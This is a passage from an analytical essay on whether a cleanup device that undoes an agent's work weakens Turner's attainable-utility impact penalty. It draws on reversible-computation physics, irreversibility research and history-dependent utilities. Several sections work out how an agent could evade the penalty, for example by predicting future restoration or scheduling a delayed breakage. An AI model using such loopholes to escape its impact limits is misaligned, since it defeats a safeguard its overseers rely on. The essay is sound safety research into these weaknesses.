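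A terabyte is $8\times10^{12}$ bits, so erasing one takes at least $2.3\times10^{-8}$ joules. That is enough energy to lift a one-gram paperclip about two thousandths of a millimetre. Physicists widely accept this limit, and experimenters have measured heat close to it when erasing single bits. Some critics consider the usual arguments for it circular.

A computer can avoid most erasures. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can without discarding information. It keeps a history of every step, copies the answer onto blank tape, and then runs the computation backwards, which clears the history. At the end, the tape contains only the original input and the answer. This cleanup reverses everything except the answer, and in the ideal case it needs no energy.

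### The least irreversibility between two states

Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, worked out how much irreversibility is unavoidable when a computer turns one string of bits, $x$, into another, $y$. They use conditional complexity, written $K(y|x)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $y$ when given $x$. The least number of irreversible bit operations is, up to a small logarithmic term,

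$$K(y|x) + K(x|y)$$

The first part is the information the computer needs at the start to make $y$. The second is the leftover information about $x$ that it has to erase at the end.

Suppose $x$ is a terabyte of random data and $y$ is a terabyte of zeros. A very short program produces the zeros, so $K(y|x)$ is almost nothing, but $K(x|y)$ is the full $8\times10^{12}$ bits because the zeros contain no information about the old data. If $x$ is instead the first eight trillion binary digits of π, a short program can recreate it. An agent that recognises the digits can clear the disk while generating almost no heat, but one that mistakes them for noise generates as much heat as it would erasing random data. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) restates physicist Wojciech Zurek's general rule that entropy need not increase at all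 if the new string contains everything needed to compute the old one.

Apart from logarithmic terms, physics sets no minimum above zero on the total heat released by doing something and then undoing it. Heat is proportional to the bits erased minus the bits supplied, since a computer can, in principle, use the randomness it introduces to draw heat back out of its surroundings. Turning $x$ into $y$ therefore requires a net erasure of $K(x|y) - K(y|x)$ bits, turning $y$ back into $x$ requires $K(y|x) - K(x|y)$ bits, and the two add up to zero.

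Bennett and colleagues give an example of how this can work, using two unrelated random strings $x$ and $y$ of the same length. They prepare a third string with a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Flipping the bits of $x$ wherever the third string has a 1 turns it into $y$, and flipping the same positions again turns $y$ back into $x$. The third string never changes, and the computer erases nothing. An agent that keeps such a record can switch between $x$ and $y$ indefinitely.

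The same holds for matter, as long as the agent does everything slowly. Melting a gram of ice at 0 °C takes about 335 joules of heat, and each molecule gains about 3.8 bits of entropy. An ideal engine running between a room at 20 °C and the melting ice could extract about 24 joules of work, and refreezing the water would take the same 24 joules. But if somebody leaves the ice on a table, it melts without doing any work, and the 24 joules for refreezing have to come from elsewhere. Physics supports this part of Turner's argument, that free energy can't be recovered once an action has wasted it, but no physical law requires the action to waste it.

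The zero is only a limit, and Bennett and colleagues stress that no feasible computation reaches it. For a process such as melting, the excess entropy falls in inverse proportion to the time allowed. For computation, it falls far more slowly. An agent should compress data as far as possible before erasing it, but finding the shortest description can take longer than any time one could calculate in advance.

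*A Demon that remembers* (2026) describes a related problem for an agent that has to measure and decide in real time. Reaching Landauer's limit requires very slow erasure, and such an agent can't wait that long at every step. It can instead record each result in fresh memory and erase everything slowly at the end. ofer's device could likewise save energy by working slowly, provided the agent stopped early in the epoch.

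### Hanson's reversible agents

Bennett's machine takes an input, computes, and stops, whereas a robot keeps running as the world around it changes. In *Reversible Agents*, Hanson (1992) concluded that even a robot with ideal reversible hardware would apparently have to generate entropy.

Some of the entropy increase comes from the goal itself. If an agent wants a bridge, and the finished bridge has lower entropy than the raw materials, the agent has to increase entropy elsewhere by at least the difference. It could reverse that increase later by taking the bridge apart, but then it would have no bridge. The agent wants the scaffold only as a means to the bridge, however, so it can take the scaffold down afterwards and, in the ideal case, reverse the entropy increase from putting it up.

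The goal of Hanson's agent gives it a reason to remove the scaffold but not the bridge. Impact penalties had trouble with this distinction when an agent had saved a vase and left a door open. ofer's device does not make the distinction either, since in the predicted future it removes both the bridge and the scaffold. With ideal machinery, taking the bridge apart would reverse the entropy increase from building it, so the predicted energy account would end at 100. The agent would incur almost no long-term penalty for a bridge that, in reality, stays up.

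The larger use of energy in Hanson's paper comes from observing a changing world. He imagined a robot in a maze, with four rods to feel for a wall on each side. The robot is looking for food, which is blank tape on which it can dump unwanted bits. If the walls never move, it can remember every measurement on the way in, eat, and then retrace its steps, undoing each measurement as it goes. It ends up where it started, knowing that it has eaten but not where, since remembering the place would take extra energy.

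If the walls sometimes move, the robot may return to find that a wall is no longer where it recorded it. It then cannot undo the measurement by repeating it in reverse, because that requires the wall to be in its old position. The robot must either keep the record forever or erase it and release heat. The amount of heat depends on how well the wall's old position could be predicted from the robot's remaining information. If the wall nearly always stays in the same place, erasing the record releases little heat.

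The robot can reduce the cost by undoing measurements quickly. When it reaches a dead end, it can reverse its measurements as it backs out and leave only a "dead end" tag at the entrance. The passage will often still be a dead end even if the walls inside shift, so the tag is easier to reverse. Hanson generally advised extracting a few stable facts from many short-lived data, then reversing the measurements before the world changes.

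He estimated the waste at $cfS$ bits per cycle. $S$ is the size of the robot's working memory, $f$ is the new information about the world it takes in each cycle, as a fraction of $S$, and $c$ is the fraction of that information that goes out of date before the robot can reverse its use of it. With invented values of a billion bits for $S$, 0.001 for $f$ and 0.1 for $c$, the robot wastes 100,000 bits per cycle. At a billion cycles per second, this dissipates about 0.3 microwatts at Landauer's limit, or about 900 joules over 98 years, enough to warm a cup of water by about one degree.

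This may be the largest unavoidable use of energy for an ideal agent, as Hanson suspected, but it is tiny compared with what any digger uses. Hanson called his analysis preliminary, and the formula comes from a crude model, but the estimate would have to be many thousands of times too low to matter for the meadow. Later work has refined the theory. *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* (2025) analyses agents that must answer each input before the next one arrives. In *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, Fiderer, Barth and Smith (2025) found that agents which extract work efficiently have to balance prediction against forgetting.

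Hanson was too optimistic about hardware. He expected the entropy lost per logic operation to fall below one bit by 2015, because it had been falling tenfold every five years. In 2017, Gidney's *Reversible Computation isn't Free* still put ordinary computers many orders of magnitude above Landauer's limit. Engineers have since built chips that recover part of their switching energy, but these still move thousands of $kT$ per logic node at room temperature, according to *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026). Loss proposes a design based on electron spins that could get below $kT\ln 2$, though it would run at 4 K.

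### The machinery that guides the process

All these ideal processes need something to guide them. In a textbook example, a gas slowly pushes up a piston weighed down by sand while somebody removes the sand one grain at a time. In theory, the expansion wastes nothing. Norton (2017), in *Thermodynamically reversible processes in statistical physics*, objects that this leaves out whatever removes the sand. That machinery is also subject to thermal fluctuations, which can push a delicately balanced process backwards as easily as forwards. Finishing the process therefore takes an extra push, which creates entropy.

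Norton relates the size of the push to the odds that the process ends up in its final state instead of slipping back to the start:

$$\Delta S = k \ln\frac{P_{\text{final}}}{P_{\text{initial}}}$$

Odds of 20 to 1 require about $3k$ of entropy, or $3kT$ of free energy, which is more than four times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. Odds of 72 billion to 1 require $25k$. A single molecule of gas expanding to twice its volume can reach odds of only 2 to 1, even with the lightest possible piston. Norton concludes that reversible processes are impossible at the scale of molecules.

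The same push is negligible at the scale of a meadow. Norton considers a litre of gas under a piston of about 103 kilograms. If the piston is made $10^{-19}$ kilograms lighter, the odds are 72 billion to 1 that the gas will lift it by ten centimetres. Erasing a terabyte with a separate push of $25kT$ for every bit would take 0.8 microjoules, which is 36 times Landauer's minimum but still far too little to notice.

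The push matters more for a reversible computer that takes very many molecular steps. At $10^{18}$ steps per second and $25kT$ per step, it would use about 0.1 watts, or 320 megajoules over 98 years, roughly the energy in nine litres of diesel. Norton's objection therefore raises the minimum energy for the device's computing considerably, but hardly changes the minimum for its digging.

### What real machines use

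Suppose restoring the meadow takes a digger one day and 100 litres of diesel, which contain about 3.6 gigajoules. If the digger lifts 500 tonnes of soil by two metres, the lifting takes about 10 megajoules, less than half a per cent of the fuel's energy. The rest becomes heat in the engine, the hydraulics and the ground. Ideal machinery could recover even the lifting energy when it lowered the soil again. Similarly, a hard disk that draws 6 watts and takes two hours to overwrite a terabyte uses about 43 kilojoules, nearly two trillion times Landauer's minimum.

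A cleanup device that had to stay ready for decades would also have the energy overheads that Gidney lists for a reversible computer: continually clearing out the noise that leaks in, reading and writing data, and running supporting hardware such as refrigerators. But once the device exists, both futures include its standby energy use, so it cancels out at every later action and counts only when the agent decides to build the device.

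The energy that cleanup takes in practice can add a large penalty. If making one of Turner's paperclips takes a kilojoule and the penalty is proportional to energy, overwriting the disk adds the same penalty as making 43 paperclips, and restoring the meadow adds the same penalty as making 3.6 million. Designers who start with a small budget would rule out restoring the meadow, and also building the warehouse, which probably takes at least as much fuel. Once they raise the budget enough for the agent to build warehouses, an agent with a cleanup device needs perhaps twice that budget to build the same number, or can build half as many with the original one.

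Turner's point therefore depends on how much energy cleanup takes in practice. Under the laws of physics, cleanup can't recover energy an action has already wasted, but the minimum energy needed to act and then undo the action is close to zero. Even with the corrections by Hanson and Norton, that minimum is far below what present machines use. An agent that can design better machines, keep fuller records and plan a slower cleanup can bring its own energy use closer to the minimum. The protection is therefore weaker against the very capable agent that ofer had in mind than against one that has to hire a digger.

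## When the environment cannot be put back

ofer expected the cleanup device to leave some residue, and one source he named was the irreversible nature of the environment. This residue works in favour of Turner's penalty. If the device can't undo an effect, the agent's two predicted futures end differently, and the action that causes the effect incurs much the same long-term penalty as it would without the device. Suppose the warehouse robot's meadow contains the last plants of a rare orchid. The device could lay new turf, but the orchid would still be extinct, so any goal that needs the orchid would be out of reach. The robot incurs this penalty only once, when it strips the turf.

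How much protection this gives depends on how many effects a capable device could not undo, and on whether more power or time would help it undo them.

### Kinds of irreversible effect

Some changes can't be reversed with the moves available. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player can push a box but not pull it. A box in a corner is stuck however long the player has, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. More power would help only if it added a new kind of move, such as lifting. Outside games, the available moves often depend on the tools, so a robot with better tools could reverse more changes, though no known tool would bring back a destroyed orchid.

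Given enough time, a player can sometimes free a box that looks permanently stuck against a wall. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) shows a position in which undoing such a push takes at least 17 moves, because the player has to walk round the box and push it from other sides.

Restoring a state requires a record of it. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exactly restoring something a software agent has changed. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Giving the agent more power can provide the authority but not a record that nobody made. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a rich-text editor and then reopened it, the text was gone in Chromium, Firefox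 and Safari. A specialist might still find traces of the text, but other data gradually overwrite them, so waiting makes restoration harder. Even an agent that keeps records from the start can't restore what it did not think to record or could not measure.

People may react to a change before the device undoes it. Suppose an agent publishes a false report that a bank is failing, and the device deletes it an hour later. Customers who read it may have already withdrawn their money, and other people may have noticed the queue. More time makes this worse, because each reaction causes others. More power would help only if the device could change what people remember and reverse what they did, which would be a much larger intervention than the report.

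The operators' reactions matter especially under Turner's penalty, because every goal in the penalty set scores zero once they shut the agent down. Suppose an action makes a shutdown by the end of the epoch one percentage point more likely, and each attainable utility would otherwise be 0.9. Each then falls by 0.009, so the penalty is 0.009 even if the device restores every physical object. At the invented figure of 0.002 per paperclip, this is about the same as the penalty for making four or five paperclips. For this reason, Turner expected agents to take great care not to change the chance of a shutdown.

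Changes to the weather may be the hardest of these effects to reverse, because small disturbances grow. If a disturbance doubles every two days, it is about a billion times larger after 60 days. A device with extremely precise measurements could cancel the disturbance soon after it began, but later it would need to control much of the atmosphere. More power might help, but delay makes the job harder. However, these chaotic effects add almost nothing to the penalty, because it compares expected values. A robot that drives a lorry to the meadow changes which days will be wet next year, but it can't predict which ones, so its expected hay crop is the same whether or not it makes the trip.

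Even a device with a perfect record may restore the wrong state, because the world has changed since the record was made. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on files in which an agent had edited one paragraph and a second writer had later edited another. Restoring the saved copy erased the later work in all four test files. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits had changed the same line, this method changed nothing and left the agent's edit in place. Saved plans have the same problem. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a technically consistent snapshot can contain a plan based on outdated assumptions.

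More time makes this problem worse because other people keep working. Even a more powerful device would need information about what would have happened without the agent to choose the right target, as with the oak that would have grown to fourteen metres.

The device lowers Turner's penalty as long as it restores the same state in both predicted futures, even if that is the wrong state to restore. A device that would put the whole valley back as it was on the day the robot finished building the device would therefore lower the penalty about as much as one that would remove only the robot's work. The neighbours would notice nothing while the robot kept working, but if somebody switched the robot off after ten years, the device would erase ten years of their work along with the robot's.

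### Traps

So far the agent has known which effects the device can undo. An agent that has to learn this by experiment may fall into a trap, a state it can enter but never recover from.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it doesn't know which is which. If it tries one to find out, the result is already permanent, so it can't use what it learns. If it tries neither, it may miss the high reward. No learning method can guarantee a good result without further assumptions.

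Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can make up for any mistake. Some results assume that somebody periodically returns the agent to its starting state, or that it can get from any state to any other. Others measure only how well the agent acts from the state it has reached, so an agent permanently trapped in a terrible state counts as fully successful because every action there is equally bad.

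Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current state. They measure performance by regret, the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus the total reward the agent earns. The agent asks when a situation is unlike any it has met, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. They prove that the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks can both approach zero as the number of steps grows. Earlier results by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues covered only environments with a finite number of states, where an agent can eventually ask about every state.

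The guarantee takes effect slowly when situations differ in many ways. If a state has $n$ dimensions, the limit on average regret shrinks in proportion to

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

To halve it, the agent needs $2^{2n+2}$ times as many steps, which is 16 times as many with one dimension and about four million times with ten. The agent also depends on a mentor who knows which actions are safe. A farmer could warn the warehouse robot about the orchid, but nobody has experience with a device that undoes years of work.

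The robot could learn from a small trial, for example by lifting one square metre of turf, laying it again and seeing whether the grass recovers. But such a trial doesn't reveal effects that appear only on a larger scale, such as a species dying out when its last plants are removed.

### Learning from the order of events

An agent can also learn from records of past events. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues used the order of events as evidence of whether an action is reversible. Ferret explains the idea in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls off a table shatters, so the whole glass comes before the broken one in every recording. A ball bounces back up, so in two moments picked at random, it is as likely to be on the floor first as at table height first.

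The method takes pairs of observations from an agent's history, shuffles each pair and trains a neural network to predict which came first. If the network is very confident about the order, the method treats the change as irreversible. Nobody has to label the examples, because the history already contains the right order. Both observations come from a limited stretch of time, because events that are far apart tend to be either trivial or impossible to put in order.

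Grinsztajn and colleagues proved a link between this order and reversibility. Let $\phi_\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ returns to state $s$ after taking action $a$ there. Let $\bar\phi_\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that $s$ comes later than the state that $a$ leads to, if one picks two moments at which the agent was in these states. Then

$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\phi_\pi(s,a)$$

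A value of $\bar\phi$ near zero therefore means that this agent hardly ever returns, though another agent might be able to. If the agent chooses every action with probability at least $\rho$, an action that is reversible in $K$ steps has a value of at least $\rho^K/2$. For an agent with four moves that picks one at random a tenth of the time, $\rho$ is 0.025, so the minimum for the 17-move reversal is about $3\times10^{-28}$. A minimum this small is little help in distinguishing actions that take many steps to reverse from irreversible ones. The network's estimates in Sokoban were nevertheless very accurate.

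The agent can use these estimates in two ways. It can subtract a penalty from its reward for each change that seems irreversible, which still allows the change if the reward is large enough. It can also filter its actions, rejecting any that seem too hard to reverse and choosing again until it finds one that passes.

In Sokoban, Grinsztajn and colleagues added the penalty to IMPALA, an existing learning agent, and tested it on 1,000 levels. The agent learned to solve nearly all of them and did better than IMPALA alone, which got stuck more often. According to Ferret, only about 1 per cent of the game's actions are irreversible, but about half the levels require at least one, for instance because a box has to end up beside a wall. A filter that blocked every irreversible action would therefore make those levels unsolvable.

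The filter worked well when the task required nothing irreversible. In one test, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 50,000 steps. With the best filter setting, a policy that chose its moves at random lasted all 50,000 steps, while two standard learning agents reached at most 1,152 and 2,801. In another test, an agent had to cross a field where stepping on the grass spoiled it. With the filter, the agent never stepped on the grass during training and still learned to reach its goal, though more slowly.

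In both filter tests, the network had trained on recordings of an agent moving at random. That agent dropped the pole after about 20 steps on average in one test and walked on the grass in the other. The second agent avoided these mistakes because the random agent had already made them. This is acceptable in a simulation, but the loss of a species can't be recorded until a species has been lost.

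The network may wrongly classify a move from the kitchen to the garage as irreversible if the robot always visits them in that order. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduced this risk by using agents whose behaviour kept changing and stayed partly random. The threshold for rejecting an action must be strict enough to block irreversible actions but lenient enough for the agent to learn its task. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) used a similar classifier to decide when a learning agent should call for outside help.

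### Rollback during learning

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) gives the agent an actual undo operation. The agent uses Q-learning and also estimates, for each action, how likely it is to return to its earlier state within a few steps. It penalizes actions with a low estimate. If an action turns out at least three times as bad as the agent expected, the program puts the agent back where it was.

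They tested it in two small, standard environments. In CliffWalking, the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling off a cliff. In Taxi, it delivers a passenger and loses 10 points whenever it tries to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. The table gives averages over 100,000 episodes of learning.

| Agent | CliffWalking score | Falls per episode | Taxi score | Illegal actions per episode |
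|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.2 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| With the reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.4 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| With rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

Rollback accounts for the whole improvement. The reversibility penalty made the plain agent slightly worse, apparently because it also discouraged harmless moves.

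The averages also suggest that the higher scores came from rollback removing the penalty for bad moves, which the agent seems to have kept trying about as often as before. In CliffWalking, the full method took 182.9 steps per episode, almost the same as plain Q-learning, and rolled back 3.4 of them. Its score subtracts 1 point for each of the other steps, plus the penalties for rare falls, and nothing for the moves it rolled back. In Taxi, it rolled back 111.5 actions per episode, about as many as the illegal actions the plain agent took.

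The 99.8 per cent drop in falls is therefore less encouraging for safety than it looks. An agent that can count on rollback may have little reason to become more careful, and it will do badly if it then has to work without rollback. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the program can restore the previous state, which is easy in a simulated grid and may be hard in a real system. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents built on language models. A program can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly reverse what the agent has done to the outside world, and it can't recover the time spent.

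### A short way in and a long way out

In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) instead have the agent plan around irreversible outcomes before it acts. Their planner, CoLaP, uses a world model, which is a learned program that predicts an action's results.

In one example, an agent can reach its goal in 10 steps by crossing thin ice or in 20 steps by going round. The ice breaks half the time, leaving the agent stuck for the rest of a 50-step episode. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so the 20-step detour is better. A planner that considers only one predicted future can miss this, because its world model predicts an average of crossing safely and falling through, which matches neither outcome and doesn't show the danger.

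Measuring the distance to the goal doesn't reveal the danger either, if the distance is the same in both directions. Falling takes one step, so a symmetric measure $d$ also puts the way out at one step, and

$$d(\text{fallen},\text{goal}) \le d(\text{fallen},\text{edge}) + d(\text{edge},\text{goal}) \le 1 + d(\text{edge},\text{goal})$$

The fall then appears to add at most one step. CoLaP instead learns a travel time that can differ by direction. Training raises the estimated time between randomly chosen moments but keeps it to at most one step between consecutive ones. The recordings show agents falling in but never climbing out, so the estimated time to fall in stays short while the estimated time to climb out becomes long. CoLaP then samples eight possible futures for each plan and averages their travel times.

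Across nine simulated tasks, CoLaP succeeded 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for the usual planner using the same world model. On four tasks where the irreversible outcome was the main difficulty, the success rate was 88.9 per cent when travel times could differ by direction and 61.1 per cent when they were symmetric, with everything else the same.

An agent that can recognise an irreversible outcome still has to find and carry out a safer plan, and CoLaP did this badly when tasks involved moving objects. It succeeded in only 13.5 per cent of attempts to push a block past a pit, because the safe route was too long for it to plan. The usual planner pushed the block straight across and succeeded in 37.5 per cent. When a robot arm had to carry a cube past a hole, CoLaP almost always failed because its world model barely represented the cube's position.

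CoLaP also can't distinguish a state that is impossible to leave from one that no agent left in the recordings. If the recordings had included rescuers pulling agents out of the ice, the same training would have given a shorter way out. An agent trained on records from before anyone had a cleanup device would therefore probably overestimate what the device would leave behind. This error is on the safe side because it raises the predicted penalty, and it should shrink as the agent sees more successful cleanups.

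### An agent that can undo everything

At the opposite limit, everything is reversible. Turner examined this case with the Omni Test, which checks whether an impact measure would still rate every large influence on the world as high impact if the agent suddenly gained perfect control over every particle. He took perfect control to mean the ability to turn any arrangement of the universe into any other and remain omnipotent.

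This agent's actions don't change what it can achieve. Whether or not it makes a paperclip, it can produce the best arrangement for any other goal immediately afterwards. For a goal worth at most 1 that depends only on the arrangement of the world, the change in attainable utility is $|1 - 1| = 0$. The ImpactUnit, the penalty for one paperclip, is therefore also zero. In that case, Turner's special rule gives every action except doing nothing a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the agent's task can be worth, so the agent does nothing.

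The agent stays idle only because of this special rule. Turning the Earth into paperclips would also leave its attainable utilities unchanged, so the unscaled penalty for that would also be zero. Turner called the result trivial and unrepresentative. He then considered an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware, which would still use up a little of what it has by making a paperclip. Because the agent keeps recalculating the ImpactUnit, he expected its impact budget to stay about the same, though it might make several times as many paperclips by using the budget more efficiently.

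The special rule would also stop an agent with a cleanup device that leaves no residue. The rule bars the agent from acting again if either the immediate or the long-term penalty for making the paperclip is zero. Once the device is ready, the world ends up exactly the same whether the agent makes the paperclip and stops or just stops, so the long-term penalty is zero. To keep working, the agent needs a device that leaves something behind, which it could get by programming the device to spare that one paperclip.

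## When restoring the world does not restore its value

The other source of residue that ofer named was "the irreversible nature of the utility functions". ofer did not explain the phrase, but it presumably refers to utility functions whose scores stay low even after the cleanup device has put every object back. The extinct orchid is a different case, because there the device fails to restore the world. Irreversible utility functions are history-dependent, meaning they score what happened along the way as well as how things ended up. Turner's 2018 penalty set contains many of them because it includes every computable way of scoring a history.

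### Three ways to score a mended vase

Suppose a vase breaks, stays broken for three steps out of ten, and then somebody restores it perfectly. Let $w_t$ be 1 if the vase is whole at step $t$ and 0 if it is broken. Three utility functions that all favour a whole vase give this history three different scores:

| Utility function | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The vase is whole at the end | $w_{10}$ | 1 |
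| The share of steps on which the vase is whole | $\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} w_t$ | 0.7 |
| The vase was never broken | $\min_t w_t$ | 0 |

A function of the final state does not count the breakage, and neither do the penalties of Griffin and colleagues. Under the function that counts steps, the three lost tenths cannot be recovered, but a quick repair still helps because each further step with the vase broken would lose another tenth. "The vase was never broken" drops to 0 at the first step with the vase broken and stays there, so from then on it gives no reason to mend the vase or to avoid breaking it again.

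With a deadline, when the damage happens matters more than how long it lasts. If the vase has to be whole at step 5, when guests arrive, the score is 1 if it was broken during steps 1 to 3 and 0 if it was broken during steps 4 to 6. A cleanup device that finishes the repair even one step late restores none of the value.

Some rewards are available only the first time something happens. Suppose a reward function gives 1 point for the first bunch of flowers anyone puts in a vase and nothing for later ones. Once someone has earned the point, a device could remove the flowers, dry the vase and return it to exactly its old condition, but nobody could earn the point again. Similarly, once someone has climbed a mountain, removing every footprint does not let anyone else make the first ascent.

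Adding a record to the state turns any of these into a function of the final state. For "the vase was never broken", the record is a mark that changes from 0 to 1 when the vase first breaks and never changes back. An irreversible utility function then looks just like an irreversible environment, so the line between ofer's two sources of residue depends partly on what the state includes. But no machine, however powerful, could reset this mark, because even destroying every photograph of the broken vase would not change the fact that it had broken.

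### What Turner's penalty can register

These scores cover all ten steps, but Turner's attainable utilities score only the part of a history after measurement begins. Turner chose this to largely separate what the agent can achieve from what it did earlier. "The vase was never broken" therefore becomes "the vase does not break from now on", and a vase that somebody mended before the measurement can still meet that condition.

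Suppose an action breaks the vase. The immediate penalty covers the ten steps after the break, and the agent would need three of them to mend the vase. The long-term penalty covers ten steps that follow a ten-step wait, and a cleanup device mends the vase three steps into the wait. Each function would have scored 1 if the agent had done nothing. The table treats each function as the only one in the penalty set. Its last column shows the long-term penalty if the function also scored the wait, for a total of 20 steps.

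| Utility function | Immediate penalty | Long-term penalty | Long-term penalty if the wait counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of steps | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Never broken | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The long-term penalty therefore cannot reflect damage that has already happened. But Turner applies the larger of the long-term and immediate penalties, and the immediate penalty can increase when the vase breaks, so the agent still has a reason not to break it in this case.

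A delayed breakage can avoid both the immediate and long-term penalties. Suppose the agent already has a cleanup device and puts the vase on a conveyor belt, from which it will fall three steps later. The immediate penalty depends on how well the agent could protect the vase if it began trying immediately. It could lift the vase off the belt, so all three functions still reach 1. By the time the long-term penalty starts, the device would have mended the vase. Both penalties are therefore zero for these functions. But the agent actually keeps working, so the device never runs and the vase stays broken.

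The same rule weakens deadlines and first-time rewards. A deadline that passes during the wait no longer counts toward the long-term penalty. A reward for the first bunch of flowers becomes available again, because the measurement counts the next bunch as the first.

The past can still matter through its effects. The agent's model predicts from the full history, so if the owner remembers the breakage and will lock the door from now on, the agent predicts a locked door. But the locked door is a change in the world that the device failed to undo, so it belongs to the irreversible environment.

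ofer's qualification therefore gave the penalty more credit than it deserved. ofer expected the device to leave a residue wherever a utility function could not forgive the damage, but in Turner's formula the functions have mostly forgotten the damage by the time the long-term penalty consults them. The device only has to finish before the end of the epoch. This makes the objection somewhat stronger than ofer claimed.

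Scoring the whole history would bring back the residue, but once the vase had broken, "never broken" would be worth 0 in every future the agent compared, so that function would no longer protect the vase from a second fall. Turner's version instead restarts the function at each measurement. Scoring the whole history would also make the function that counts steps very weak over a long epoch, since three days is less than a hundredth of one per cent of a hundred years.

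The simpler 2019 penalty depends even less on the past. Its goals reward only present and future states, so after a repair the calculation does not include the breakage unless the designers record it in the state.

### The bucket of water

Armstrong's robot kicks a bucket of water into a pool because the bucket is in the way of its fastest route. This example raises a different difficulty, which is how a measure could distinguish the losses that matter from those that don't. Armstrong describes three buckets. The first holds ordinary water, and refilling it from the pool reverses the kick. The second holds water whose salts somebody has carefully balanced for an industrial process, so pool water will not do. The third holds the water from a husband's final bath before he died, which his widow has kept. Refilling that bucket restores nothing she cares about, even if the new water has the right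 salts. Her utility function is history-dependent too, but she cares about where the water came from.

Almost any action does irreparable harm according to some utility function, so a robot that avoided all such harm could do almost nothing. Armstrong concluded that the robot has to kick the bucket in some cases and walk round it in others, and that only human preferences distinguish these cases.

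Krakovna answered that designers can include such information in an impact penalty in two ways. The weight on the penalty determines how much the bucket matters compared with the task. If there is a fire at the far end of the pool, designers can choose a low weight, and the robot will run through. Weights on particular states or goals determine how much the contents of this bucket matter compared with other things.

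An example with invented numbers shows why the penalty needs both. Suppose running through the pool earns the robot 0.1 more than walking round, and kicking a bucket counts as a deviation of 0.2. With a penalty weight of 0.4, the kick incurs a penalty of 0.08 and gains 0.1, so the robot kicks the bucket. It also kicks the widow's bucket, because changing the penalty weight can't separate two buckets with the same deviation. If designers give more weight to goals that need the bath water, so that spilling it counts as a deviation of 2, the penalty rises to 0.8 and the robot walks round. If a fire makes the faster route worth 0.9 more, the robot kicks either bucket, because the gain exceeds even the larger penalty.

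This works, but somebody has to supply the 2. Krakovna suggested that the robot could infer such preferences from its starting state, which people have already arranged to suit themselves. Another commenter observed that people rely on similar clues, assuming that nobody leaves something precious in a cheap-looking container, unattended and in everyone's way. Such inference would protect a vase on a mantelpiece, but probably not the widow's bucket, which looks like any other.

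Krakovna accepted that impact measures could depend on human values, but thought they should need less information about them than a system that tries to learn human values in general. Armstrong said that they were then in full agreement. He claimed that low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a low impact.

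Even choosing what the robot tracks is partly a value judgment. Another commenter pointed out that if a system's model of the world has no entry for salt, no goal in that system can protect the salt balance, and Armstrong replied that this was his argument.

Turner rejected the framing. He said that attainable utility preservation had never tried to infer from the world what it would mean for people to be minimally affected, which is very hard to do. He expected a reasonably far-sighted agent to walk round the bucket anyway, because kicking it would disturb most attainable utilities, and he saw no real risk in an agent that was too careful. He also thought the agent didn't need a theory of molecules, since its goals could refer to its sensor readings. He cared that the agent should not take away people's power, so that they could still get it to do what they wanted.

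Armstrong granted that leaving the bucket alone is harmless in this example, but insisted that in other cases the robot must kick it. Krakovna then argued that Turner and Armstrong should agree if designers use human preferences to choose the penalty set, and that otherwise the penalty may be the same whether or not anyone values the water. Turner called this a cogent summary and said that the deeper disagreement was about what an impact measure needs to do.

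Turner's position is consistent, but it leaves the widow's case unsolved. Goals about sensor readings cannot distinguish bath water from pool water if the two look alike, except through later events such as her reaction. If a robot spills her water, she can still switch it off as easily as before, so by Turner's standard little has gone wrong. That may be an acceptable limit for a measure meant to prevent catastrophes, but it means a low penalty is not evidence that the robot has spared what people value.

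### Elliot on restored nature

The widow treats the origin of the water as part of its value. Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1982) defends valuing landscapes in the same way. In his example, a mining company wants to dig up coastal dunes for rutile, a titanium ore. It accepts that the dunes have value in themselves and promises to restore them afterwards, so that any loss is temporary. Elliot calls the claim that recreating something of equal value makes up for the destruction the "restoration thesis".

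Such promises mattered politically in Australia. The deputy prime minister suggested that mining on Fraser Island could resume once the public knew more about the companies' reclamation work. But an official inquiry had earlier found that even successful regrowth would not matter if the aim was to protect a natural area, because mining would forever destroy the impression of a wild island.

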